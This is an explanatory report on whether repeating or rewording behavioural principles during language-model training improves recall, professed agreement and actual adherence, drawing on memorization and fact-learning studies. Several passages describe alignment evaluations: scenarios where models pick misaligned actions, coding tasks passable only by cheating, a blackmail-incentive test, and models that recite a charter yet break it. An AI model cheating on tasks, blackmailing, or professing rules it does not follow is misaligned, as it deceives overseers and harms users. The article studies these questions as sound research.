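# Does repeating and rephrasing behavioural principles during training strengthen adherence?

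## Background on training a model with statements of its own principles

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Companies that build such models for the public write down how they want them to behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its document a constitution. Both cover matters such as honesty, dangerous requests and what to do when instructions conflict.

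The document affects the model only if the developer uses training to instil its content. One way is to train on principle-stating text, which describes how a model should behave or does behave, and sometimes why. Developers can produce such text in bulk, so a model can train on the same few principles thousands of times in different wordings. This could plausibly make the model follow the principles more reliably, or mainly make it good at talking about them. Telling which has happened takes some knowledge of how training works and what researchers measure afterwards.

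### Tokens, weights and prediction

Software splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of one. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them, in most current models) that training changes a little at a time. Everything the model retains from training is stored in these weights.

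For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the sentence "The assistant does not deceive the user," the last word adds about 1.61 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and about 0.11 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the sum, then moves on to more text.

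The training formula does not refer to honesty, so a model could predict a sentence about its own honesty perfectly and still deceive users. If training on the sentence changes the model's conduct, the reason is that the same weights also produce its replies, so learning to predict a description can affect behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is.

### Where principles can enter training

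Most of the text a model is trained on comes in pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI, including pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Pretraining text includes statements of principles whether or not the developer wants them, because the web contains a lot of writing about how AI systems behave, including science fiction. The developer can also add such text deliberately. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports on models of 6.9 billion weights trained from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic documents, which a language model wrote as training text, showing AI systems acting well when the stakes were high. In tests using written scenarios with two possible actions, the model trained without these documents chose the misaligned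 action 45% of the time, and the model trained with them did so 9% of the time. After both had gone through the same later training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the figures were 34% and 9%.

The next stage, midtraining, has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. The paper uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, plus a further stretch for very long documents. The kind relevant to principles is further training on documents before the model learns to act as an assistant. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, call this "alignment midtraining" when the documents contain facts, rules or motivations intended to influence later behaviour.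 The documents look like ordinary pretraining text and have no user and assistant turns. Other researchers use the term "synthetic document fine-tuning" for a process that *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes as mechanically equivalent. Alignment midtraining is appealing partly because developers can add the documents late in training without starting over. Tice and colleagues found that adding theirs only in the last tenth of base training captured most of the benefit.

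In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to answer as an assistant by training on example conversations. The loss is the same as before, but developers usually compute it only on the tokens of the assistant's reply. Most of these examples show behaviour without stating a principle. An example can state one if a user asks what the assistant values and the reply explains, or if the reply includes written reasoning that cites a rule.

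In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader's instructions can include a written principle, which then affects every score, though the model being trained may never process it.

The system prompt comes last. It is a set of instructions that the developer or a business customer places before a conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a principle in the system prompt can affect only that conversation and has to be included each time.

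### A short history of written principles

Written principles were first used in training indirectly, to revise and judge a model's answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) started with an Anthropic model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that tend to draw out harmful answers. The model answered, then followed one instruction to criticise its answer on a stated ground and another to rewrite it. These instructions were drawn at random at each step from a set of 16 principles, many of them quite similar. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In a second phase, a model judged pairs of answers against a randomly drawn principle. These judgements helped to train a preference model, which scores answers, and the scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

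The finished assistant had trained on answers that the principles helped to produce and select. It had not trained on the principles.

Rewording already played some part in this work. Bai and colleagues report that drawing on many principles, rather than using one for all comparisons, made the preference model notably more robust. That was a qualitative impression, and in a separate test the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. This evidence is about varying the wording of a grader's instructions, so it doesn't show how varied wording affects a model that trains on it.

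OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a safety policy to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI placed the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, had a model produce reasoning and an answer that referred to the policy, and then deleted the policy from the example. A model fine-tuned on these examples had to learn to produce the policy's content from its weights, because it had no policy text to copy from. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning, using a grader that could read the policy. The paper calls this the first approach to teach a model the text of its safety specifications directly, and contrasts it with Constitutional AI, which used the specifications only to generate training labels.

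By 2026 developers were also training models on documents about the specification. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, published that January, explains why the company replaced its earlier list of standalone principles with a long document that gives reasons. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from it, including material that teaches its content, conversations where it might apply, and rankings of possible responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mentions stabilising Claude's character through "training on documents like this one". Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) then described Anthropic's experiments with a large corpus of synthetic documents on the constitution in *Teaching Claude Why*. Baines and colleagues discuss a related method, model spec midtraining, which trains a model on such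 documents before fine-tuning it on examples.

### One principle in four forms

Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the rule "do not deceive the user". Real specifications contain similar rules. Claude's constitution, for example, lists "Not attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", where "principal hierarchy" covers Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and its users. Each time the model processes the rule during training, in whatever wording, is one exposure. The developer has four options for what these exposures contain.

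| Form | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Exact repetition | "Do not deceive the user." The same sentence again, word for word. |
| Paraphrase | "Never leave the person you are helping with a false belief." Other words, but still a rule in a list of rules. |
| Varied documents | From an invented trade magazine: "The hotel had one cheap room left and would rather have sold the suite. Its booking assistant mentioned the cheap room anyway. The developer trains it not to mislead guests, who rarely forgive a lie about money." |
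| Demonstration | A conversation in which a guest asks whether the hotel has anything cheaper, and the assistant names the cheap room and its price. The rule appears nowhere. |

The forms differ in content as well as wording, which complicates comparing them. The paraphrase in the table is stricter than the original because it also covers false beliefs that nobody meant to cause. The magazine passage adds a reason, a setting and a cost to the hotel. If a model trained on varied documents turns out more honest than one trained on exact repetition, the cause may be the variety itself or the reasons and worked cases that came with it.

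The magazine passage also contains something close to a demonstration. This also happens in real corpora. Baines and colleagues noticed that their synthetic documents included many explicit examples of models following the rules, and they had to build a separate set without these examples to test the effect of description alone. Wording can also vary between telling a model how to behave and describing how it behaves. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents framed as what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like in practice, and what Claude prefers to do.

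A demonstration does not show why the assistant acted as it did. The assistant that names the cheap room may be following a rule against deception, following a rule to save guests money, or simply answering the question it got. These explanations fit the example equally well and lead to different behaviour only in situations the example does not cover. Much of the hope for training on text that states principles is that the text can specify which rule the example illustrates.

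### Recall, professed agreement and adherence

Researchers check three outcomes after training. Recall is whether the model can state the principle when asked. To test it, researchers ask the hotel assistant what its rules are on deceiving guests. Professed agreement is whether the model endorses the principle or says it would act on it. To test this, they ask the assistant whether it would hide a cheap room if the manager preferred that. Adherence is whether the model acts on the principle, including when doing so has a downside or the situation is new. To test this, they give the assistant a revenue target, have it serve a guest, and check what it tells the guest.

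A questionnaire collects only statements, hence the word "professed". Askell and colleagues hope for "genuine understanding and, ideally, agreement" from Claude, as well as adherence. A model's statements are weak evidence of understanding or agreement, because training on text that states principles gives the model practice in predicting such statements.

An experiment by Baines and colleagues shows that two models can give similar answers about their principles but follow them at very different rates. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading runs under a charter whose rules do not depend on price, and trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter. The charter is a norm, but an invented one with little moral weight. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two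 later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew against the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both models still recalled the charter's clauses and expressed a preference for rules over profit at roughly equal rates.

A few contrary examples can change what a model does in a task without changing its answers about the rule. This can happen because a recall question names the rule and so cues the text that the model trained on. A task seldom names the rule, so the model has to recognise without prompting that the rule applies, while other things it has learned favour another action.

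A study can also miss a gain if models already follow the tested rules fully without the extra training. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations that clearly favoured the charter, the models followed the demonstrated rules fully whether or not they had trained on the charter documents. A researcher who tested only those rules would have concluded that the documents did not improve adherence.

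The effect also depends on how closely the test resembles the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to use the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and reports about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three scored in the expected order. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. The multiple-choice format probably explains some of this. Picking the better of two described actions measures something closer to professed agreement than to adherence, and the fall from 45% to 9% in the original study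 comes from the same kind of question.

The outcomes are often correlated. Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models trained on different mixes and amounts of constitutional documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values, and did better on a test that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone. This is encouraging, but more and better documents could have raised all three scores even if recall had no effect on the other two. In the same project, reinforcement learning improved factual recall but did not change the open-ended scores. The models also answered differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think".

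### Why evidence about facts bears only indirectly on norms

Much of the controlled research on repetition and paraphrase concerns facts, because a researcher can invent a fact, control every exposure to it, and mark the answer right or wrong. Recall is most of what there is to test with a fact, but a model also has to follow a norm when other instructions or the task's rewards favour something else. Often it must interpret the norm first. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls honesty a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". For example, the Model Spec's rule against lying can conflict with its rule about warmth, and the document resolves this by allowing politeness but ruling out white lies.

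Studies of how models learn facts are still relevant, because what a rule says is itself a fact, and "Claude does not deceive users" is a factual claim about a character that the model will later play. Kutasov and colleagues similarly call the constitution new knowledge and suggest that documents suit it because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents. Research on facts should therefore be a fair guide to how many exposures a model needs, and how varied they must be, before it can state a principle. It gives much less reason to expect that the model will follow the principle. Following a principle also doesn't always depend on being able to state it, since the assistants that Bai and colleagues trained in 2022 became less harmful without training on the text of any principle.

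## Repeating a text word for word

The simplest way to expose a model to a principle more often is to show it the same text again. Researchers have closely studied exact repetition of ordinary text and facts, but the experiments described here did not test behavioural principles. They measured how well a model predicts a text, reproduces it or answers questions about it, so their results are mainly about recall.

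### A larger weight on the same signal

Suppose a corpus contains document d exactly n_d times. The loss on the whole corpus counts each document as often as it appears:

L(θ) = Σ_d n_d · ℓ_d(θ)

Here ℓ_d is the next-token loss on a single copy of d. With the weights fixed, identical copies have identical losses, so n copies reduce to one term multiplied by n. A rule that appears 300 times therefore counts 300 times as much as a rule that appears once, but its gradient has the same direction as that of a single copy.

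The formula ignores timing. In practice, the model processes the copies at different times, so earlier copies have already changed the weights when it reaches a later one. For every token, training raises the model's score for the correct choice with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that choice. For the last word of "The assistant does not deceive the user," the strength is 0.8 when p is 0.2, 0.1 when p is 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99, at which point another copy changes very little.

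Repetition also changes what the model has left to learn. Early copies can lower the loss in ways that carry over to other text, for example by making honesty a more likely topic wherever a sentence describes the assistant. But even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could not predict from it whether this sentence will use "deceive" or "mislead", or "user" rather than "customer". That part of the loss falls only if the weights store the wording, which lowers the loss on every later exact copy but would not help if the text never appeared again.

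Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, work out how copies differ from fresh examples in linear regression, a far simpler kind of model. The model is given only some of the variables that determine the answer, and the missing ones act as noise. The variance of the summed noise grows in proportion to r across r independent examples, where the noise partly cancels, but in proportion to r² across r copies of one example, where the noise is the same each time. Copying an example therefore amplifies its incidental features along with the pattern it illustrates. In a sentence that states a principle, those features would include the exact words.

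### Memorized wording

An early study of web text found that language models copied less of their training data word for word when duplicates were removed from it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, examined C4, a widely used collection of web pages in which one 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on two versions with duplicates removed, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass over the original collection, 1.9% of the tokens the model wrote were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. For the models trained without duplicates, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%. These models predicted new text at least as well, so the extra copies had done little to improve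 the first model's predictions on other text.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how memorization depends on the number of copies of a text in the training data. They used the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection. They drew sequences that occurred there between 2 and about 900 times, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens, and counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced those 50 tokens exactly. The memorized share rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000 would. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points.

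To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same test to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Prompt length also mattered. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. A model can therefore store wording without reproducing it until the prompt closely matches the text that came before that wording in training. A customer's question about hotel rooms doesn't closely match the opening of a list of rules, so it may not lead the model to reproduce them.

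In both studies the copies were already in the data, and text that people copy often may be simpler or more formulaic than other text. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem in *Hubble* by assigning copy counts at random. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized the same insertions better than models trained on 500 billion.

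Training that improves a model's memory of a text can worsen its performance on closely related tasks. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights learned to name the right web page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and page, it ranked the correct page first for 67.4% of the trained pairs. On new queries for pages in the same set, accuracy fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16, barely above the 13.7% it had before training on any of these pairs. The experiment tested associations between queries and addresses, which are very different from behavioural norms. However, a developer who tested only the trained pairs would have seen steady improvement and might have mistaken it for better performance on new queries.

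### Damage to the rest of the model

Heavy repetition can also make a model worse at unrelated text. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% from a small subset repeated many times. They kept these shares fixed and varied the size of the subset, and so the number of repeats. A model with 800 million weights did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, predicting new text about as badly as a model half its size.

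Fewer repeats of a larger subset did less harm, and so did many more repeats of a tiny one. The researchers suspect that in the middle range the subset is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity. Copying suffered most, which they tested by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. With only 3% repeated data, at the worst repeat count, some models copied as badly as models a third of their size, although their general prediction worsened by the equivalent of at most a 15% cut in size. Induction heads, the parts of the network that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, also weakened.

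Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with more modern training budgets and again found that a moderate number of copies did the most harm. The most harmful number fell from about 1,400 copies for a model with 34 million weights to about 155 for one with 344 million. With that many copies, the larger model did no better than a model trained without repeats using two-thirds of the computation.

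However, a developer adding principles would rarely give a tenth of all training to a few repeated pages. The insertions by Wei and colleagues made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and the models showed no loss of general ability. This kind of damage is therefore a reason to watch the share of training that repeated text takes up, but it doesn't show that a small amount of repeated text is harmful.

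### How many passes remain useful

A related literature asks how often a model can go through an entire corpus before the repeats stop helping. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion weights. One large model made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than that of a model which had seen 178 billion different tokens once. To summarise all the runs, they fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

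D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that came out at about 15. The formula gives these values:

| Passes over the same text | Worth this many passes' worth of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| 300 | 16.0 |

Under this formula, repetition can become useless but never harmful, but Muennighoff and colleagues note that some of their own runs got worse partway through. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) includes this harm in its equation. Each repeat still teaches the model something, but it also adds a penalty for overfitting, which is fitting the training text at the expense of performance on new text. The penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, and it is steeper for larger models and smaller amounts of unique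 text.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs that repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes when training was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was long. Of the repeated runs they could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter finished worse than the single pass. Their models were small and trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting, so the exact counts may not carry over.

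The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated one kind of specialised text at a time inside a larger mixture of web pages. In one set of comparisons, they fixed the share of training given to the specialised text, so that more repeats meant less unique material. Going from one pass to four barely worsened the prediction of new mathematics text. For Wikipedia, two passes worsened prediction slightly, and more than two worsened it sharply. They conclude that no universal threshold exists, which qualifies the rule of thumb of about four passes that many readers took from the 2023 work.

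Li and colleagues also tested how many times to use a fixed text, which is closer to the decision a developer faces. They held the unique text constant and replaced web pages with the repeats. The best number of times was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Repeating is more attractive in this comparison because the repeats replace unrelated web text rather than new text of the same kind.

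It is hard to say how well a model specification would tolerate repetition. Li and colleagues found that the text their models predicted best could also be repeated the most. Chai and Xiong, using a different measure, found nearly the opposite. Repetition did harm soonest for sources with a less varied vocabulary, above all code, while books showed no harm even after 16 passes. The studies differ in many ways, including whether fresh web text accompanied the repeats, and neither included anything like a list of rules.

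The effect of model size is clearer. Repetition harms larger models about as much as small ones, or slightly less, when the amount of unique text grows with the model, but it harms them more when that amount is fixed. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes over the same billion tokens fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. A specification stays the same length however large the model is, so it resembles the fixed case. The 2026 paper *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* also reports that drawing on a limited pool of documents did little harm to small models, but that the harm grew rapidly with model size.

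### Forgetting between exposures

So far this section has considered only how many times a text is repeated, but the timing may also matter because models forget. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data as they continued pretraining OLMo, an open model. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps. After every step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from the passages, both in the original sentences and in new ones.

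The probability jumped after each exposure and then sank until the next. The model learned the fact because each jump started from a slightly higher point than the one before. After the last exposure, the decline followed a regular curve:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

R(t) is the share of the total gain remaining t steps after the last peak, and a sets the speed of forgetting. R(t) falls with the logarithm of t, so forgetting is quick at first and then slows. The model loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. In tests on the original sentences midway through pretraining, a was 0.25 after exact copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Exact copies produced bigger jumps, but by step 2,000 both conditions were at about the same level.

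If the gap between exposures is long enough for the whole gain to disappear, the gains don't accumulate. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold and propose it as the reason models fail to learn rare facts however long they train. They estimated it by extending the fitted curve, so its exact value is uncertain. It also depends on the training set-up. Cutting the batch, the amount of text the model processes per step, from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter in tokens.

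Copies too close together are wasteful for a different reason, since the model already predicts the text well by the time it sees the next copy. Chai and Xiong gave models the same text the same number of times in different orders. Repeating each portion many times in a row raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with returning to each portion once per pass. Shuffling the order of the portions within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

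Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, borrowed a schedule from flashcard software that brings a text back soon if the model predicts it badly and later if the model predicts it well. They tested it on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights that answered 54.3% of questions about older Wikipedia text correctly. Training on newer text alone cut this to 11.7%. Accuracy was 25.2% when old texts were mixed in at random, as a nominal fifth of each batch, and 49.0% when they were scheduled. The system could exceed the nominal fifth when no new text was due, so part of the gain may come from extra exposures to old texts. With a model of 3 billion weights, the advantage over random mixing was much smaller, 51.6% against 46.2%.

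The end of training matters most for what the finished model retains. Wei and colleagues found that models could forget text they had seen repeatedly if it appeared only in an early phase of training. But adding text late has a drawback. Li and colleagues found that models tolerated fewer repeats when the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, began to fall earlier in training. They suggest that models fit repeated text more closely while the changes are small.

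### What this predicts for a short list of principles

The following is inference, because these experiments used other kinds of text. If a developer showed a model a list of 20 rules, about 500 tokens long, 300 times during midtraining, the repetitions would total about 150,000 tokens. That is about 0.08% of a 190-million-token corpus, the size Baines and colleagues used for their invented charter.

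Such a small share seems unlikely to damage the model generally. The model does seem very likely to memorize the text word for word, especially if the model is large and a prompt resembles the start of the list. Users might then be able to extract the text, as one user did in 2025 with a long document about Claude's character.

Most of the 300 exposures would probably add little beyond this. Taken at face value, the 2023 formula implies that all 300 are worth no more than 16 different lists of the same length. The formula was made for whole corpora, so applying it to a single list is a big stretch, but there is also more direct evidence. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating a source text stopped helping after about 20 exposures. Whatever number the developer chooses, spacing the copies through the run should work better than showing them in one block,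 and some should come near the end.

Adherence is the hardest outcome to predict. The search experiment suggests that the model could answer questions about the list more and more accurately while its conduct in unfamiliar situations stays the same or gets worse. Accurate recall still has some value. Under OpenAI's deliberative alignment, for example, a model that misremembers the policy will reason from the wrong rule, and exact repetition could help prevent that. But exact repetition gives the model no practice in noticing that a rule applies when nobody has mentioned it.

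## Rewording a statement

Rewording a rule each time it appears in training prevents the model from doing well by memorising a single sentence. This is meant to make the model learn the content in a form it can use when a question or task is worded differently. Most of the experiments on this tested facts, and one tested simple instructions. None tested a behavioural principle, so the results are better evidence about recall and the use of knowledge than about adherence.

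### Why different wordings might help

Repeating a sentence exactly in the training data quickly makes a model favour that wording. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted copies of one sentence from each pair into the training data, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the two. After as few as four copies, models gave the inserted wording the higher probability more often than chance.

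Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, explain how a change of wording could help. They treat each token of a document as the answer to a small exercise, with the text before it as the question. In one of their invented biographies, the model has to predict "General Dynamics" after "His field of study was Marketing. He was employed at". A user who asks where this man worked wants the same answer after quite different words. If the training text gives a fact in M wordings, the average loss on the answer is:

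L = −(1/M) Σ_w log p_θ(y | c_w)

Here y is the answer and c_w is the text before it in wording w. When all M texts are copies, the contexts are identical, and the model can use anything in them to predict the answer, including an accidental phrase. When the wordings differ, a clue lowers every term only if it occurs in every context. The man's name occurs in all of them, so linking the employer to the name lowers every term. Memorizing each wording separately would lower the training loss just as well, so the account is a claim about which solution training finds more easily, and it needs experimental support.

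Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 1,000 such biographies, using either one text or three paraphrases per person. The model answered unseen questions much more accurately when trained on the paraphrases, though it also saw more text in each training pass.

*KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea without paraphrasing. It replaced a random share of the input tokens, chose new replacements on every pass, and left the tokens to be predicted unchanged, so the model almost never saw the same context twice. On questions about technical manuals, invented companies and obscure Wikipedia subjects, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary training and 27.7% after training with the corrupted input. Since the model received no new statement of the facts, this is good evidence that stopping it from relying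 on an exact context helps by itself. Combining the method with paraphrases gave the best results.

The account applies better to facts than to rules. In a factual statement, an answer such as "General Dynamics" stays the same when the sentence around it is reworded. "Do not deceive the user" and "Never leave the person you are helping with a false belief" share almost no words, so no fixed answer links them. A model can benefit from their shared meaning only if it already represents deceiving someone and leaving them with a false belief in similar ways. Large pretrained models probably do, but these experiments did not test this.

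Rewording can also change a rule by accident. Zhu and colleagues worry that paraphrases written by a language model will alter facts, and suggest varying only the formatting, such as the spacing or quotation marks around a document.

### Invented biographies

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could learn the question format from fine-tuning, but it could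 learn the test answers only from the biographies.

Every version of the experiment used the same number of training steps, enough for the model to read about each person roughly 540 times. Only the variety of the text changed:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
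| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Rewording and reordering together produced the rise from 9.7% to 96.6%. Rewording alone produced about a third of that rise, and reordering alone produced more.

The model in the first row failed on questions even though it had memorized the biographies. Given the text before an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, had the same trouble with questions.

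To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on the standard biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date, who went to this university, works at this company". A question that gives only the name leaves out most of those clues. When the model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the model had read any of them. In further tests where the model read only the name, the attributes the classifiers could recover were also the ones the fine-tuned model could give in answers.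 This is the most direct support for the idea that variation links content to its subject.

Varying some people's biographies also improved accuracy for people whose biographies did not vary. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy for the original group, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding books and Wikipedia pages instead did not have this effect, and the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format. A developer might similarly be able to reword only some of its rules, provided the others appear in the same kind of text.

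Mixing questions and answers into the original training also worked, without rewording the biographies. When the researchers did this for half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half from a single standard biography of each person.

These were very small models that had read nothing but biographies, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a model that already knows English. But *How do language models learn facts? (2025)*, which adapts the same biographies, still treats varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than just memorizing sentences. The benefit is not universal, however, since *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* reports that it depends on batch size and model size.

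### Stating a fact and using it

The part of this research most relevant to behavioural principles distinguishes stating a fact from using it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights that had already learned to answer questions. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts conflicted with what the models already knew, and before this training the smaller model answered 4% of the questions correctly.

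The researchers compared two kinds of training text. The first stated a fact in one sentence, repeated in two fixed formats. The second gave 24 varied examples of the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in some scenario, and contrasts with the common belief the fact contradicts.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked it to state the fact, and others required it to apply the fact, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also gave credit for stating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without drawing the conclusion. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model could produce the fact but not use it.

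Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated sentence, and 3 to 4 points higher after training on the varied examples. This held for both model sizes and, in the smaller model, whether training changed all the weights or only a small added set.

When O'Neill and colleagues increased training on the repeated sentence from 24 steps to 192, the model was still good at stating the fact when asked, but it did not improve consistently on questions that required using the fact.

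The varied examples might have done better because some of them spelled out the fact's consequences. To check, the researchers trained a model on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or a restatement of it. With 192 steps in both conditions, the gap was 5.4 points, compared with 27.4 for the repeated sentence. The model had therefore learned to use the facts without seeing examples of their use. However, it had still practised answering questions, and a list of reworded rules would not provide that practice.

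A model that can state a melting point but not apply it resembles one that can recite a rule but does not recognise when the rule applies. However, a task can reward a model for breaking a rule, whereas nothing in these tests rewarded the model for ignoring the melting point.

### Learning one fact after another

A model also has to retain a principle as it learns other things. O'Neill and colleagues taught the smaller model twenty facts in sequence and then asked about the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned each fact from a repeated sentence, and 46% when it had learned each from varied examples. On a second set of facts, it scored 2.9% and 36.8%.

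They also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model has the fact in its system prompt and the model in training learns to match the copy's answers without seeing the fact. This resembles the step in deliberative alignment where OpenAI deletes the policy from the training example. With the same varied prompts, three forms of distillation kept between 13% and 31%. Training on written answers that contained the fact worked better.

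The researchers then asked whether varied examples make a fact more durable or make later training less destructive. They taught a model one fact in either style, followed by ten more facts in either style, and tested the first one. They repeated this for 24 different first facts, with these average results:

| How the model learned the first fact | Correct after ten later facts, each as a repeated sentence | Correct after ten later facts, each in varied examples |
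|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The style of the first fact made no clear difference to retention. Changing the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average. If principles behave similarly, rewording them will do little to protect them from narrow, repetitive training afterwards, so a developer would also need to look at the later data.

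O'Neill and colleagues found 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the sentence stating that fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. These results suggest that the model had lost access to the fact more than the fact itself, though the researchers did not show that they could recover the right answers.

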